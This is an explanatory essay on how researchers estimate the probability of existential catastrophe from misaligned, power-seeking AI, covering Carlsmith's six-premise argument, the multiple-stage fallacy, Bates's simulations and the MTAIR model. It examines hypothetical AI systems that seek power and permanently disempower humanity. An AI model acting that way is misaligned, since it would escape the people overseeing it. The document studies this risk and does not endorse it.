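Reviewers can reach the same total from very different probabilities. Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer both put the total risk at about 2%. Wallace doubts that anyone will build APS systems by 2070 but thinks that misaligned ones would very probably do great damage. The anonymous reviewer expects the systems to arrive and expects people to prevent the damage. If APS systems became feasible tomorrow, the risk would be 17% by Wallace's numbers and 2.5% by the anonymous reviewer's.

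The superforecasters' medians for the first four premises imply a 10.4% chance of a trillion-dollar failure, close to Carlsmith's 13.5%. The superforecasters differ more from him on what follows such a failure, giving 5% to premise 5 and 40% to premise 6. Carlsmith said in 2023 that he had moved only somewhat in their direction. He saw premise 6 as largely an ethical question, on which he had less reason to defer to forecasters.

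A later summary, the Longterm Wiki's *Carlsmith's Six-Premise Argument*, gets this comparison wrong. It lists the superforecasters at 25% on premise 3 and 35% on premise 4, but the final medians are 58% and 25%. A reader of the wiki would conclude that superforecasters think alignment is easier than Carlsmith does, when they think it is harder.

The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their median estimate of the overall risk. Part of the gap arises because a product of medians need not equal the median of the products. But some forecasters gave overall estimates far from the product of their own six probabilities. One forecaster's probabilities multiply to 0.4%, but that person put the overall risk at 15%. These forecasters may have counted routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out, or the decomposition may not have matched how they thought about the problem.

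Several of the first reviewers objected to the decomposition. Soares merged the later premises into one. Lifland wanted a model of what it takes to reach a safe state, and thought the focus on avoiding catastrophe gave too little weight to the number of actors who could each cause one. Nanda wanted a separate step for warning shots, smaller failures that alert people to the danger. The second anonymous reviewer thought the model neglected the link between catastrophes from misaligned AI and those from human misuse.

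### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for splitting an event into many steps, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying, which can make almost anything look unlikely. As an example, Soares cites the forecaster Nate Silver's stage-by-stage argument about Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. People who want to look reasonably uncertain will put something like 50% on each step, so n steps give a total of about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the method.

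The bias is worst when the steps are nearly certain. Someone who believes each of six steps is 97% likely, but feels safer writing 85%, will report a total of 38% when their beliefs imply 83%. A commenter on the *Reviews* page noted that even irrelevant steps have this effect. Ten extra factors, each given 99% instead of 100% out of modesty, lower the total by about a tenth.

The reviewers' numbers are some evidence of the bias. Soares got 77% from a version with three premises and 69% when he filled in all six. Garfinkel had expected a couple of percent and was surprised that his answers implied 0.4%. Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65%, but the answers multiply to 44%, a difference Kokotajlo attributed partly to the multiple-stage fallacy. In each case the longer calculation gave the lower number, but this doesn't show which number is closer to the truth.

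Carlsmith checked his estimate by cutting the argument to three premises: APS systems become feasible (65%), aligned ones are much harder to build (35%), and misaligned ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is 4.6%, close to the original total. The agreement is weak evidence, because he had grown used to the six-premise version and tried to keep the two consistent. The totals are also slightly incoherent, because the short version has the lower probability even though it drops the premise about incentives and so covers every scenario in the long version and some others. Carlsmith regards differences of this size as noise.

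Carlsmith's main defence is that some events require many things to happen. Multiplying probabilities is the right way to estimate the chance of a lottery win, a shark attack and a lightning strike all happening on the same day. With fewer premises, an estimator who answers a single question about catastrophe may overlook steps that have to occur. Carlsmith thinks the arrival of AI, the difficulty of alignment and humanity's failure to cope are separate claims that a person can doubt for largely separate reasons, which would make three premises about the minimum.

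### Routes outside the chain

Yudkowsky also criticizes the listed steps for leaving out some routes to the outcome. Carlsmith accepts that this makes his product a lower bound. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or accidentally deploy a misaligned system that didn't look attractive to deploy. Systems that fall short of the APS definition might also seek power. Carlsmith would add one or two percentage points for such cases. The figure also excludes catastrophes that don't involve AI seeking power, such as those caused by people misusing AI.

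The bound holds only if the six probabilities are right. If the probability of premise 3 should be 10%, the product is about 1.3%, and adding the risk from the omitted routes might not bring the total up to the bound.

Soares thinks the missing routes matter more than Carlsmith allows. Carlsmith replies that almost any such route includes the damage, the disempowerment and the catastrophe, so only premises 2 and 3 leave much room for exceptions. He doubts that the exceptions account for close to half of the total risk.

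Another way to handle a missing route is to add it to the formula, as Growiec and Prettner do:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over key decisions, and p₃ that its goals conflict with human flourishing. The second term covers an AI that starts out with good goals, and p₄ is the probability that it later causes a catastrophe because nobody can correct them. With every value at 0.5, the first term contributes 12.5% and the second 6.25%, so a model without the second term would miss a third of the risk. Growiec and Prettner knew of no expert estimates for their four probabilities. They chose illustrative values to match overall estimates that well-known people had already given.

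### Which outcome needs everything to go right

The forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* uses Carlsmith to illustrate conjunctive models, in which catastrophe requires all of several conditions, and Soares to illustrate disjunctive models, in which any one condition is enough.

Carlsmith also wrote his argument in positive form, listing ways things could turn out fine, and got about a 95% chance that they would. A commenter on the forum version, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, objected that this was very high confidence that no such disaster would occur. Soares thinks the positive version doesn't answer his criticism, because any one item on the list is enough for survival. Someone who puts 50% on each of six such items gets a 63/64, or 98%, chance of survival, just as someone who puts 50% on each of six steps required for disaster gets a 1/64, or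 1.6%, chance of disaster.

Soares thinks survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. He offers an example with three requirements: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and competently. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. He chose these numbers, which are not his own estimates, to show that a cautious person could reach a 77.5% risk of catastrophe by the same method that gave Carlsmith 5%.

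Carlsmith answers that the result depends on the claim that survival needs all three, and that this claim is clearly not certain. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years of warning, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. Soares's calculation gives no weight to muddling through. If q is the chance of surviving when at least one requirement fails, and survival is certain when all three hold, the total is:

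P(survival) = 0.225 + 0.775 × q

With q at 0.5, survival rises to 61%. q would have to be about 0.94 for survival to reach Carlsmith's 95%. The blog post *Success without dignity* sketches how developers might build powerful, safe AI without much competence, but concedes that many readers will find this account vague and wishful.

Much of the disagreement about q concerns warning shots. Soares calls COVID-19 a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics and predicts that governments still won't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. He also thinks few AI systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to kill everyone, so a useful warning may never come. Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong reactions to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He expects that an AI disaster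 that killed millions would lead to research bans and intense international cooperation.

### Unpacking the premises

A premise can depend on causes that the model doesn't show. In November 2022 a specialist in modelling inference problems argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that estimators should bring these hidden parent propositions into the open. The specialist gave a simple example. Suppose there is a 30% chance that building human-level AI is feasible, and an 80% chance that someone builds it if so. The product is 24%. Now suppose the second number depends on incentives, which have a 60% chance of being strong. With strong incentives the chance of a successful build is 90%, and without them it is 5%:

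0.3 × (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.168

The estimate drops from 24% to about 17% because the new numbers imply a 56% chance that someone builds a feasible system, down from the old estimate of 80%. If the estimator had already averaged correctly over strong and weak incentives, adding the node would have left the total unchanged. The node is useful here because it lets the estimator see that the two judgements conflict.

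Structure does change the result when one hidden cause affects several steps. Suppose incentives also influence deployment, which has a 90% chance of happening if they are strong and a 20% chance if they are weak. An estimator who still puts the chance of strong incentives at 60% will put the chance of deployment at 62%. But if someone has built the system, incentives were almost certainly strong (96%), which raises the chance of deployment to 87.5%. The chance of both building and deployment is then 14.7%, compared with 10.4% for the estimator who ignores the shared cause. The specialist warned mainly that shared causes make people overconfident, because evidence that looks independent may have a single source, but in a chain like this one, overlooking them makes the total too low.

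Carlsmith agrees that a good argument turns such factors into premises. For AI, he suggests factors such as very fast progress and a generally incompetent response from society. He sees a limit to this, because the technical difficulty of alignment seems to have little to do with when AI arrives or how well governments react.

The specialist's full model is a Bayesian network with uncertain inputs, drawn mostly from earlier estimates by AI experts and forum contributors. It gives a 1.7% risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070, about a third of Carlsmith's original figure, and 6.5% by 2100. If human-level AI exists by 2070, the figures are 5.3% and 11.2%. The network differs from Carlsmith's model in both inputs and structure, so the lower total for 2070 doesn't isolate the effect of unpacking. Separating the two effects would require running Carlsmith's judgements through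 both models.

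## "Dissolving AI Risk" and the use of distributions in place of single numbers

Carlsmith gave each premise a single number, although he called the numbers unstable. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a 2022 essay also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum under the pen name Froolow, Bates replaced each number with a distribution of values to represent what modellers call second-order uncertainty. Bates concluded that the risk was almost ten times lower than most experts thought. Most of that difference comes from the kind of average used to summarise the results.

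Bates, whose background is in health economics, wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker. The fund put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 15%, assuming someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. It gave 3% as an example of an estimate low enough to change its plans. The essay later won $25,000 in a similar contest that drew 135 entries. Schukraft notes in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges do not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

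### The survey and the simulated totals

Bates searched two online forums for models that listed the steps to catastrophe and gave each a probability, but found only Carlsmith's model and ten reviews that reused it. Because the Future Fund's question took AGI as given and left out deliberate misuse, Bates dropped the premise about whether AGI is possible, added a step about misuse and removed the 2070 deadline. Forty-two readers of forums and blogs that discuss AI risk then answered a survey. Fourteen described themselves as at least marginally expert.

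| Step, given the steps above it | All | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI meets situations that give it power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
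| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Direct estimate of the total | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The averages for the six steps are geometric means of odds. Bates changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%, because a probability of 100% has infinite odds. The essay treats the 18.7% in the table as the naive estimate, which ignores uncertainty.

To include the uncertainty, Bates simulated 5,000 totals. Each run picked one person's answer for each of the six steps, with a separate random draw for each step, and multiplied the six answers. The method comes from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), which calls the results synthetic point estimates. About half of Bates's totals were below 3%, and about one in 20 were 50% or higher. The geometric mean of odds of all the totals was 1.6%, which became the headline figure.

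Bates explains the result by arguing that low and high draws do not cancel out. Six draws of 60% give a total of 4.7%. If the fifth draw is 10% instead, the product of the first five is 1.3%, and even a sixth draw of 100% can't raise it, so one low draw is enough to make a whole run look safe.

Several checks gave the same lopsided pattern. With only the experts' answers, 35 to 40% of totals were below 3%, compared with about half in the main analysis. The share was similar when Bates used the estimates of Carlsmith and his reviewers, took AGI as certain and multiplied the odds on the other premises by 1.5 to match the Future Fund's 15%. Bates admits that this adjustment has no methodological justification. The unadjusted estimates also produced mostly low totals. Merging the six steps into four made very low totals rarer but hardly changed the geometric mean. To test the method, Bates varied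 each of Carlsmith's numbers by no more than 1%, and the pattern disappeared, as it should when the inputs are nearly certain.

These checks show that wide disagreement about the inputs produces many low totals, but not that 1.6% is the right summary. A commenter on the forum asked about outliers, so Bates removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, and the geometric mean rose to about 7%. Bates called this an important limitation that the essay had overlooked.

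Almost all of the respondents put the total risk above the headline figure of 1.6%. All 44 people who answered a 2021 survey of researchers working on long-term AI risk also gave higher estimates, the lowest being 1.9%. Bates replied that people can overlook a subtle statistical point, as earlier writers on alien civilisations had done. Whether people did so here depends on how averages of products behave.

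### Means and medians

Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. An analyst who ignores the spread uses the average, 0.5, for both and gets a total probability of 0.25.

With the spread included, there are four equally likely combinations. Both probabilities are low in one of them, which gives a total of 0.01. Both are high in another, which gives 0.81. In the other two, one is low and one is high, so the total is 0.09. The median has fallen from 0.25 to 0.09, but the mean is still 0.25:

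(0.01 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.81) / 4 = 0.25

Low totals are more common, but the rare high totals are large enough to balance them. High draws therefore compensate for low ones across runs, not within a single run.

This holds for any two independent probabilities. Write E[x] for the mean of x. The covariance of x and y measures how far they tend to be high or low together:

cov(x, y) = E[(x − E[x]) × (y − E[y])]

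Multiplying out the brackets and simplifying gives E[xy] − E[x]E[y]. Rearranged, this becomes:

E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y)

If x and y are independent, their covariance is zero, so the mean of their product equals the product of their means, however wide each distribution is. The same holds for six independent steps, because they can be multiplied one at a time.

The survey data fit this pattern, as adding the spread left the mean almost unchanged. In reply to a comment, Bates multiplied the arithmetic means of the answers to the six questions and got 9.74%. The arithmetic mean of the 5,000 simulated totals was 9.65%. The small difference is probably due to missing answers and random sampling.

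The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore has two parts, and both come from the method of averaging. The naive estimate used the geometric mean of odds within each step, which gives more weight to confident answers. For answers of 50% and 99%, it gives 91%, while the arithmetic mean is 74.5%. Switching to arithmetic means within the steps lowers the estimate from 18.7% to 9.7%. Summarising the simulated totals by their geometric mean of odds then lowers it to 1.6%, because many of the totals are very low.

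### Steps that move together

Now suppose the two probabilities in the two-step example are always equal, so that both are 0.1 or both are 0.9. The total is then either 0.01 or 0.81, with a mean of 0.41. Each probability is always 0.4 away from its average, in the same direction as the other, so the covariance is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Adding this to 0.25, the product of the averages, gives 0.41. If one probability were always low when the other was high, the covariance would be −0.16 and the total would always be 0.09.

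The effect grows with the number of steps. With six steps of this kind, the mean total is 1.6% if they are independent and 27% if they are perfectly correlated, even though each step has the same distribution in both cases.

One commenter applied this to the survey. If one person answers 10% to all six questions and another answers 99%, their totals are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. Drawing each answer separately gives 64 possible combinations, only two of which match a view that either person holds, and the mean of the resulting totals is 2.6%. The commenter thought real respondents might differ in this way, since someone who is optimistic about one step is often optimistic about the others.

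Bates had already warned in the essay that the method was "incredibly brittle" to correlated inputs, and called this the strongest argument against it. But a table of the correlations between answers reassured Bates. Although there were more correlations than chance would produce, most involved the alignment step, and the essay's pattern had persisted when some of the steps were merged.

A more direct test is to multiply each respondent's own six answers and then average the totals. At another commenter's suggestion, Bates compared the two methods:

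| | Answers mixed between people | Each person's answers kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Arithmetic mean | about 9.6% | 17.3% |

Bates judged that mixing might lower the result by about half, which was too little to invalidate an argument about orders of magnitude. But a reduction of that size would move the arithmetic mean from slightly above the Future Fund's 15% to well below it.

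Whether to keep each respondent's answers together depends on why those answers are correlated, which can't be determined from the survey. Someone who gives low answers throughout may have a coherent reason, such as believing that advanced AI will be easy to control, and mixing their answers with other people's loses that reasoning. If they are just optimistic by temperament, the correlation reflects a bias, and there is less reason to preserve it.

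Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, also warns against treating the parts of such a model as a simple chain. Grossi discusses a model of AI catastrophe like the "Swiss cheese" models of accidents, in which harm must pass through a hole in every layer of defence. Grossi argues that, because of how the layers relate to each other, someone with no view either way should give doom a higher probability than first appears.

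### Why the fall is an illusion

The MTAIR project (Modelling Transformative AI Risk) built a version of Carlsmith's model in which users can widen the spread of the probability for every premise. With Carlsmith's numbers as the starting point, the median total risk falls from 5% to about 0.75% as the spread grows. The modellers asked why being less sure of one's beliefs should make the world safer, and whether research that reduced uncertainty would then make catastrophe more likely.

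They answer that the fall in risk is an illusion, because a decision about risk depends on the mean. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of L and has probability p, the expected loss is p × L. When p itself is uncertain, the expected loss is E[p] × L, so any two distributions of p with the same mean give the same expected loss. The mean in the MTAIR model falls very slightly, but only because the modellers fix the median of each input as they widen its spread, which shifts the input's mean. The fall disappears if they fix the means instead.

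A commenter on the essay made the same point with a bet. One coin is fair, and another lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. You win $80 if both land heads and lose $20 otherwise. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, so its mean is 25%, and the bet is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds puts the chance at about 9%, which would imply an average loss of about $11. Someone who used the mean and could repeat the bet with new coins each time would make money.

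Bates replied that the preference for the geometric mean was weak and that the essay's real subject was the distribution. Another commenter objected that a probability of a probability has no meaning of its own, because the two levels combine into one number. Bates answered with the example of a house that seems to have a 10% risk of fire each year. If a bad electrician wired it, the true risk is 50%, and otherwise it is 1%. The owner would want to know who wired it, because the sensible response is to replace the wiring in the first case and do very little in the second. The example gives a good reason to investigate, but an insurer should still use 10% until someone has looked.

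The MTAIR modellers also point out that the effect reverses if the model multiplies probabilities to get the chance of survival rather than catastrophe. Suppose humanity survives only if it solves two problems, and the chance of solving each is 0.1 or 0.9. The median chance of survival is 0.09, so the median risk is 0.91. If each chance were fixed at 0.5, the risk would be 0.75. The uncertainty raises the median risk but leaves the mean at 0.75. An analyst who reports medians can therefore move the total risk in either direction by choosing which outcome to break into steps.

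One critic thought the essay made the multiple-stage fallacy worse, because a few people's overly low answers can dominate the simulation's result. The critic expected that a survey about what survival requires would give a much higher risk, and thought that figure would be just as biased. Bates agreed that the model's structure needed its own analysis, but had found no other published model to use and doubted that a different structure would necessarily raise the risk of this particular kind of catastrophe.

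A follow-up essay in 2023 tested one such change with the same survey. It allowed for the possibility that researchers solve alignment, or that some other disaster strikes, before AI causes a catastrophe. This lowered the mean risk estimate from 9.8% to 6.7%, whereas using distributions in place of single numbers had not changed the mean.

### The Fermi paradox

The method works for the Fermi paradox, the problem it was designed for. The paradox is that alien civilisations seem likely, given the huge number of stars, yet we see no sign of them. Researchers usually estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the rate of star formation and the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins.

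Sandberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simplified galaxy of 100 billion stars. The chance of a civilisation at each star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. If every factor is 0.1, the chance per star is one in a billion, and the expected number of civilisations is 100. The probability of an empty galaxy is then about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When they drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time.

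The expected number of civilisations is still 100 in the second calculation, because the factors are independent. But whether there are any civilisations at all depends on how often the product is very small. The MTAIR modellers call this a question about a quantile, meaning how much of the distribution lies below a certain point. With realistic ranges for the seven factors, Sandberg and colleagues found a mean of 27 million civilisations in our galaxy and a median of 0.32. They put the probability that the expected number is below one at 52%, and treat this as roughly the chance that we are alone.

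In the Fermi calculation, if the expected number of civilisations is N, the chance of an empty galaxy is about e^(−N). Because N is uncertain, the overall chance is the mean of e^(−N), which can be large even when the mean of N is in the millions. In the AI models, the product is already the probability of catastrophe, so the overall probability is simply the mean of the product.

Spread would affect AI risk if the world had to survive several projects that shared the same unknown level of danger. Suppose ten projects all carry the same risk, which is 0.01, 0.09 or 0.81, as in the independent two-step example. If their outcomes are otherwise independent, the chance of surviving all ten is 42%, compared with 6% if each project had a known risk of 0.25. Bates lists the assumption of a single AGI as a weakness of the essay, but that assumption is also why the spread does not affect the mean.

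Correlated factors are a possible problem for the Fermi calculation too. Sandberg and colleagues treat the factors as uncorrelated, but they checked two ways the factors might be linked, through life spreading between planets and through gamma-ray bursts that sterilise whole regions. The effect was modest in both cases. Their result is also less fragile than the one about AI because the uncertainty is far wider. They use a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude for the rate at which life begins, whereas most of the survey's answers about AI are within one or two orders of magnitude of each other.

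### Which premise to study

The spread is still useful for deciding what to investigate. Suppose one step has a probability of 0.1 or 0.9 and another has 0.4 or 0.6, so the mean total is again 0.25. Learning the first step's probability would move the total to 0.05 or 0.45, while learning the second's would move it only to 0.2 or 0.3. If an expensive safeguard is worth buying whenever the risk is above 0.1, only research on the first, more uncertain step could change the decision.

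Bates looked for such steps by comparing the safe simulated runs, with totals below 3%, and the dangerous ones, with totals above 35%. Answers on incentives were much the same in both groups, so learning more about them would do little to distinguish safe runs from dangerous ones. Many of the safe runs had low answers on the difficulty of alignment, around 20% or less, but almost none of the dangerous runs did. The most informative steps were whether someone would deliberately give the AGI a catastrophic task and whether its power would grow until it disempowered humanity. Bates recommends studying the growth of its power first, because a deliberate catastrophe would be a disaster anyway. The self-described experts also differed most from the other respondents on whether the AGI's power would grow to that point.

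The ranking assumes that disagreement between people is a good guide to what research could settle. A commenter gave a counterexample. One person thinks survival depends on something like a coin toss, so no research will move the probability from 50%. Another thinks alignment is either very easy or very hard, with survival chances of 99% or 1%, and that we don't yet know which. The survey accepted only single numbers, so both would answer 50%, and their answers would show no spread even though research could teach the second person a great deal. Some real respondents told Bates that their views had two peaks, which one number couldn't express. A survey meant to guide research would need to ask each person for a distribution and what evidence would change it.

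## The MTAIR model and the weighting of experts and rival views

Bates gave every survey respondent equal weight and used only an adapted version of Carlsmith's argument. The MTAIR project's 2023 interactive model lets users give some reviewers more weight than others, and weigh Carlsmith's six premises against more general reasons to expect or doubt a catastrophe.

The project started as a map of disagreements about AI risk. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), builds on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The map covers possible routes to human-level AI, how quickly such AI might improve, what safety research could achieve and how people might lose control. An arrow from one node to another means that learning about the first should change the estimate for the second, whether or not the first causes the second. The team hoped to put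 experts' probabilities on the whole map. The 2023 model is much narrower, and Carlsmith's argument is its only detailed account of how a catastrophe would happen.

The model has about 150 objects and runs in a web browser on Analytica, a program for building probabilistic models. Users set the probability of each of the six premises with a slider, and the model multiplies these probabilities. They can also load the answers that Carlsmith and his reviewers gave.

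### Setting the weights

The modellers call Carlsmith's argument an inside view because it works through the steps to catastrophe. An outside view is based on the record of similar cases. They discuss five outside-view arguments. The first is that humans displaced other species by being more intelligent, so AI that surpasses human intelligence might displace us. The second is that past predictions of catastrophe have often been wrong, partly because forecasters underestimate how hard people will work to prevent disasters they foresee. The third and fourth are that futurists have a poor record and that people tend to overestimate new technologies. The fifth is that this century is unlikely to be the most important in history, although the modellers also give the counterargument that economic growth is now too fast to continue for more than a few thousand years.

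Users condense these arguments into two ratings, each from 0 (the considerations imply no risk) to 1 (they imply certain catastrophe). They then assign weights to the two ratings, to their own answers and each reviewer's, and to the six-premise model as a whole. The outside view has a fixed weight of 1, so giving the six-premise model a weight of 3 makes it count three times as much as the outside view.

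Suppose a user's own answers imply a 6% risk, and the user gives equal weight to a reviewer whose answers imply 12%. The estimate from the six-premise model is then 9%. The user rates the argument about displaced species at 3% and the record of failed predictions at 0.5%, and gives the failed predictions four times the weight, so the outside view comes to 1%. If the model takes a weighted arithmetic mean, the last step is:

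total = (w × 9% + 1%) / (w + 1)

The total is 7% when w is 3 and 5% when w is 1. The modellers don't specify their formula. If the last step used the geometric mean of odds, the totals would be 5.3% and 3.1%, so the choice of formula affects the total about as much as the choice between these two weights.

Participants in a later workshop on the model wanted to give the outside view more weight than the default did, and suggested a ratio of 1 to 1. They pointed out that financial markets were not behaving as if transformative AI was near, and that few outsiders had closely examined the arguments about alignment. Both reasons describe the situation in 2023, so a weight based on them should change as the situation changes.

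### Fitting a curve to the reviewers' answers

The model can also treat the reviewers' answers to each premise as a sample from a wider range of expert opinion. It converts each answer to log-odds, also called the logit:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

It then fits a normal distribution to the logits and converts it back to probabilities, giving a logit-normal distribution. The modellers set the curve's median to the reviewers' median, and its variance on the logit scale to the variance of the reviewers' logits. For example, answers of 20%, 50% and 80% have logits of −1.39, 0 and 1.39, with a standard deviation of 1.39. About a twentieth of the fitted curve lies below 6% or above 94%, although no reviewer gave an answer that extreme.

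A single unusual answer can make the curve much wider. On premise 3, the difficulty of alignment, Thorstad gave 0.1%, while the other reviewers gave between 15% and 90%. Including Thorstad's answer raises the standard deviation of the logits from about 1.2 to 2.5. With the median held at 50%, the middle two-thirds of the curve runs from 8% to 92% instead of 23% to 77%.

The modellers report a median risk of 9.15% among the reviewers. When they add the fitted curves, half of the simulated totals are below 1% and a tenth are above 15%.

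The 9.15% appears to be the product of the median answers to the six premises. Among Carlsmith and all the individual reviewers except Levinstein, whose review came later, those medians are 65%, 80%, 50%, 65%, 57% and 95%, which multiply to 9.15%. Ten of these people gave answers for all six premises. Multiplying each person's own answers gives ten totals with a median of 4.3%.

The rest of the fall comes from the spread of the curves and from the way the model combines them. As in Bates's simulation, one low draw can greatly lower the result of a whole run. If a premise has a median of 95% and its logits have a standard deviation of 2, a draw one standard deviation below the median is 72%, and a draw two standard deviations below is 26%.

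The model also draws each premise independently. If the answers were perfectly correlated, so that someone at the median on one premise was at the median on all of them, the median total would stay at 9.15% however wide the curves were. The modellers accept that the answers are probably correlated, but they don't include an estimate of the correlations in their model or work out how much of the gap would remain if they did. As with Bates's totals, the low median is not by itself a reason to expect less harm.

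### Pooling before or after multiplying

The table shows the results of four pooling rules for the ten people who answered every question. The figures in the third column come from multiplying each person's six answers and then pooling the ten products. Those in the last column come from pooling the ten answers to each premise and then multiplying the six results.

| Rule | Formula | Multiply, then pool | Pool, then multiply |
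|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n | 16.3% | 7.1% |
| Trimmed mean | arithmetic mean without the highest and lowest values | 11.8% | 8.6% |
| Median | middle value, or the mean of the middle two | 4.3% | 10.8% |
| Geometric mean of odds | o / (1 + o), where o = (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n) and oᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) | 2.0% | 7.2% |

In the six-premise version, Soares gave 100% to the second and sixth premises. The geometric mean of odds can't be calculated with a probability of 100%, so the last row uses 99% for both answers, as Bates did.

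The arithmetic mean of the totals is 16.3%, about eight times the geometric mean of odds, which is 2.0%. Each depends heavily on one person. Removing Soares, whose six answers multiply to 69%, lowers the arithmetic mean to 10.5%. Removing Thorstad raises the geometric mean of odds to 6.9%.

Pooling the answers to each premise before multiplying moves the arithmetic mean from the highest of the four results to the lowest, just below the geometric mean of odds. The arithmetic mean falls because people who gave high answers to one premise tended to give high answers to others, and pooling each premise separately loses that pattern. The geometric mean of odds rises because odds grow very quickly as a probability approaches 100%, so near-certain answers on single premises pull the pooled figures up. No one's total is close to 100%, so pooling the totals mostly avoids this effect. A plain geometric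 mean of the probabilities would give 1.7% in either order, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

Carlsmith's questions are conditional, which favours multiplying each expert's probabilities before averaging across experts, if the average is an arithmetic mean. Suppose one expert gives 90% to a first step and 80% to a second step given the first, while another gives 10% and 20%. Their totals are 72% and 2%, with a mean of 37%. The pooled probability of the first step is 50%, so the pooled probability of the second given the first must be 74% for the product to equal 37%. This is higher than the ordinary average of 50% because the first step, if it happens, is evidence for the views of the expert who expected it, and that expert should have nine times the other's weight on the next question.

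There is still a case for starting with the premises. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, argue that a group can reason as an individual does, by settling the probabilities of basic events and working out what follows. To find the chance of rain and heat together, for instance, the group would pool the probability of each and then apply an estimate of their correlation, which could also come from the individuals. A model that pools the premises and multiplies them as if they were independent leaves out this correlation.

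### Arguments for the pooling rules

One forecasting researcher who worked on MTAIR recommends the geometric mean of odds as a default, mainly because of its track record. *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (Satopää et al., 2014) compared rules for combining forecasts, using 69 geopolitical questions and 1,300 forecasters. The geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. A version that pushed the pooled odds further from even did better still, which suggests that the forecasters were underconfident.

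An analysis of 847 resolved Metaculus questions found the same order. The arithmetic mean had a Brier score (average squared error, so lower is better) of 0.138, the median 0.134 and the geometric mean of odds 0.130. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the arithmetic mean to 0.122, twice the gain from switching to the geometric mean of odds. These tests are only weak evidence about existential risk, where estimates differ by factors of thousands and no question of the same kind has resolved.

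The theoretical argument for geometric pooling concerns new evidence. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, explain that geometric pooling is "externally Bayesian", meaning that a group gets the same result whether it pools before or after everyone updates on the same evidence. If two experts estimate 10% and 50%, and new evidence triples the odds, the geometric mean of odds gives 50% in either order. With the arithmetic mean, updating first gives 25% and 75%, which average 50%, but pooling first gives 30%, which the evidence raises to 56%. Someone who controlled when the evidence came out could therefore influence the group's conclusion.

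*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5%, so the three probabilities add up to 97.5%. A commenter replied that they can be rescaled to add up to 100%, but then the probability of the first event would depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two. The arithmetic mean gives each event a third without rescaling. It is also exactly right when one expert has the correct model, the others add no information, and nobody knows which expert is correct.

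Critics of the geometric mean of odds also object to its effect on decisions. Suppose a safe option is worth 10, and a risky one is worth 500 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Two experts put the chance of success at 10% and 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is about 5%, which makes the risky option worth about 25. The geometric mean of odds gives about 1%, which makes it worth about 5. If the pessimistic expert's estimate fell to one in a billion, the risky option would be worth less than the safe one even with a prize of 500,000. That seems absurd to these critics, because the other expert still puts the chance at 10%.

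The same critics don't favor the arithmetic mean in every case. If two estimates of an institution's annual chance of failing are 10% and 0.1%, its expected lifespan is 10 years under the first and 1,000 years under the second, for an average of 505. Pooling the probabilities first gives an expected lifespan of about 20 years with the arithmetic mean and 100 with the geometric mean of odds. It is better to calculate the quantity that matters under each estimate, then average the results.

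The median and trimmed mean have a simpler justification, which is that they limit the influence of careless or badly calibrated answers. If nine people give a lottery ticket a one in 100 million chance of winning and the tenth says one in 10, the arithmetic mean is about 1%, while the median and trimmed mean are both one in 100 million. However, both methods would also remove the influence of the tenth answer if that person were the only one who had looked up the odds.

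All four rules give a result between the lowest and highest estimates, which can be wrong when people have different evidence. For example, three players are each dealt one of a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. The first two each look at their own card and report a 50% chance that the third player will win. Either of them would have reported 0% if they had the king, so the third player must have it and is certain to win, but all four rules would give 50%.

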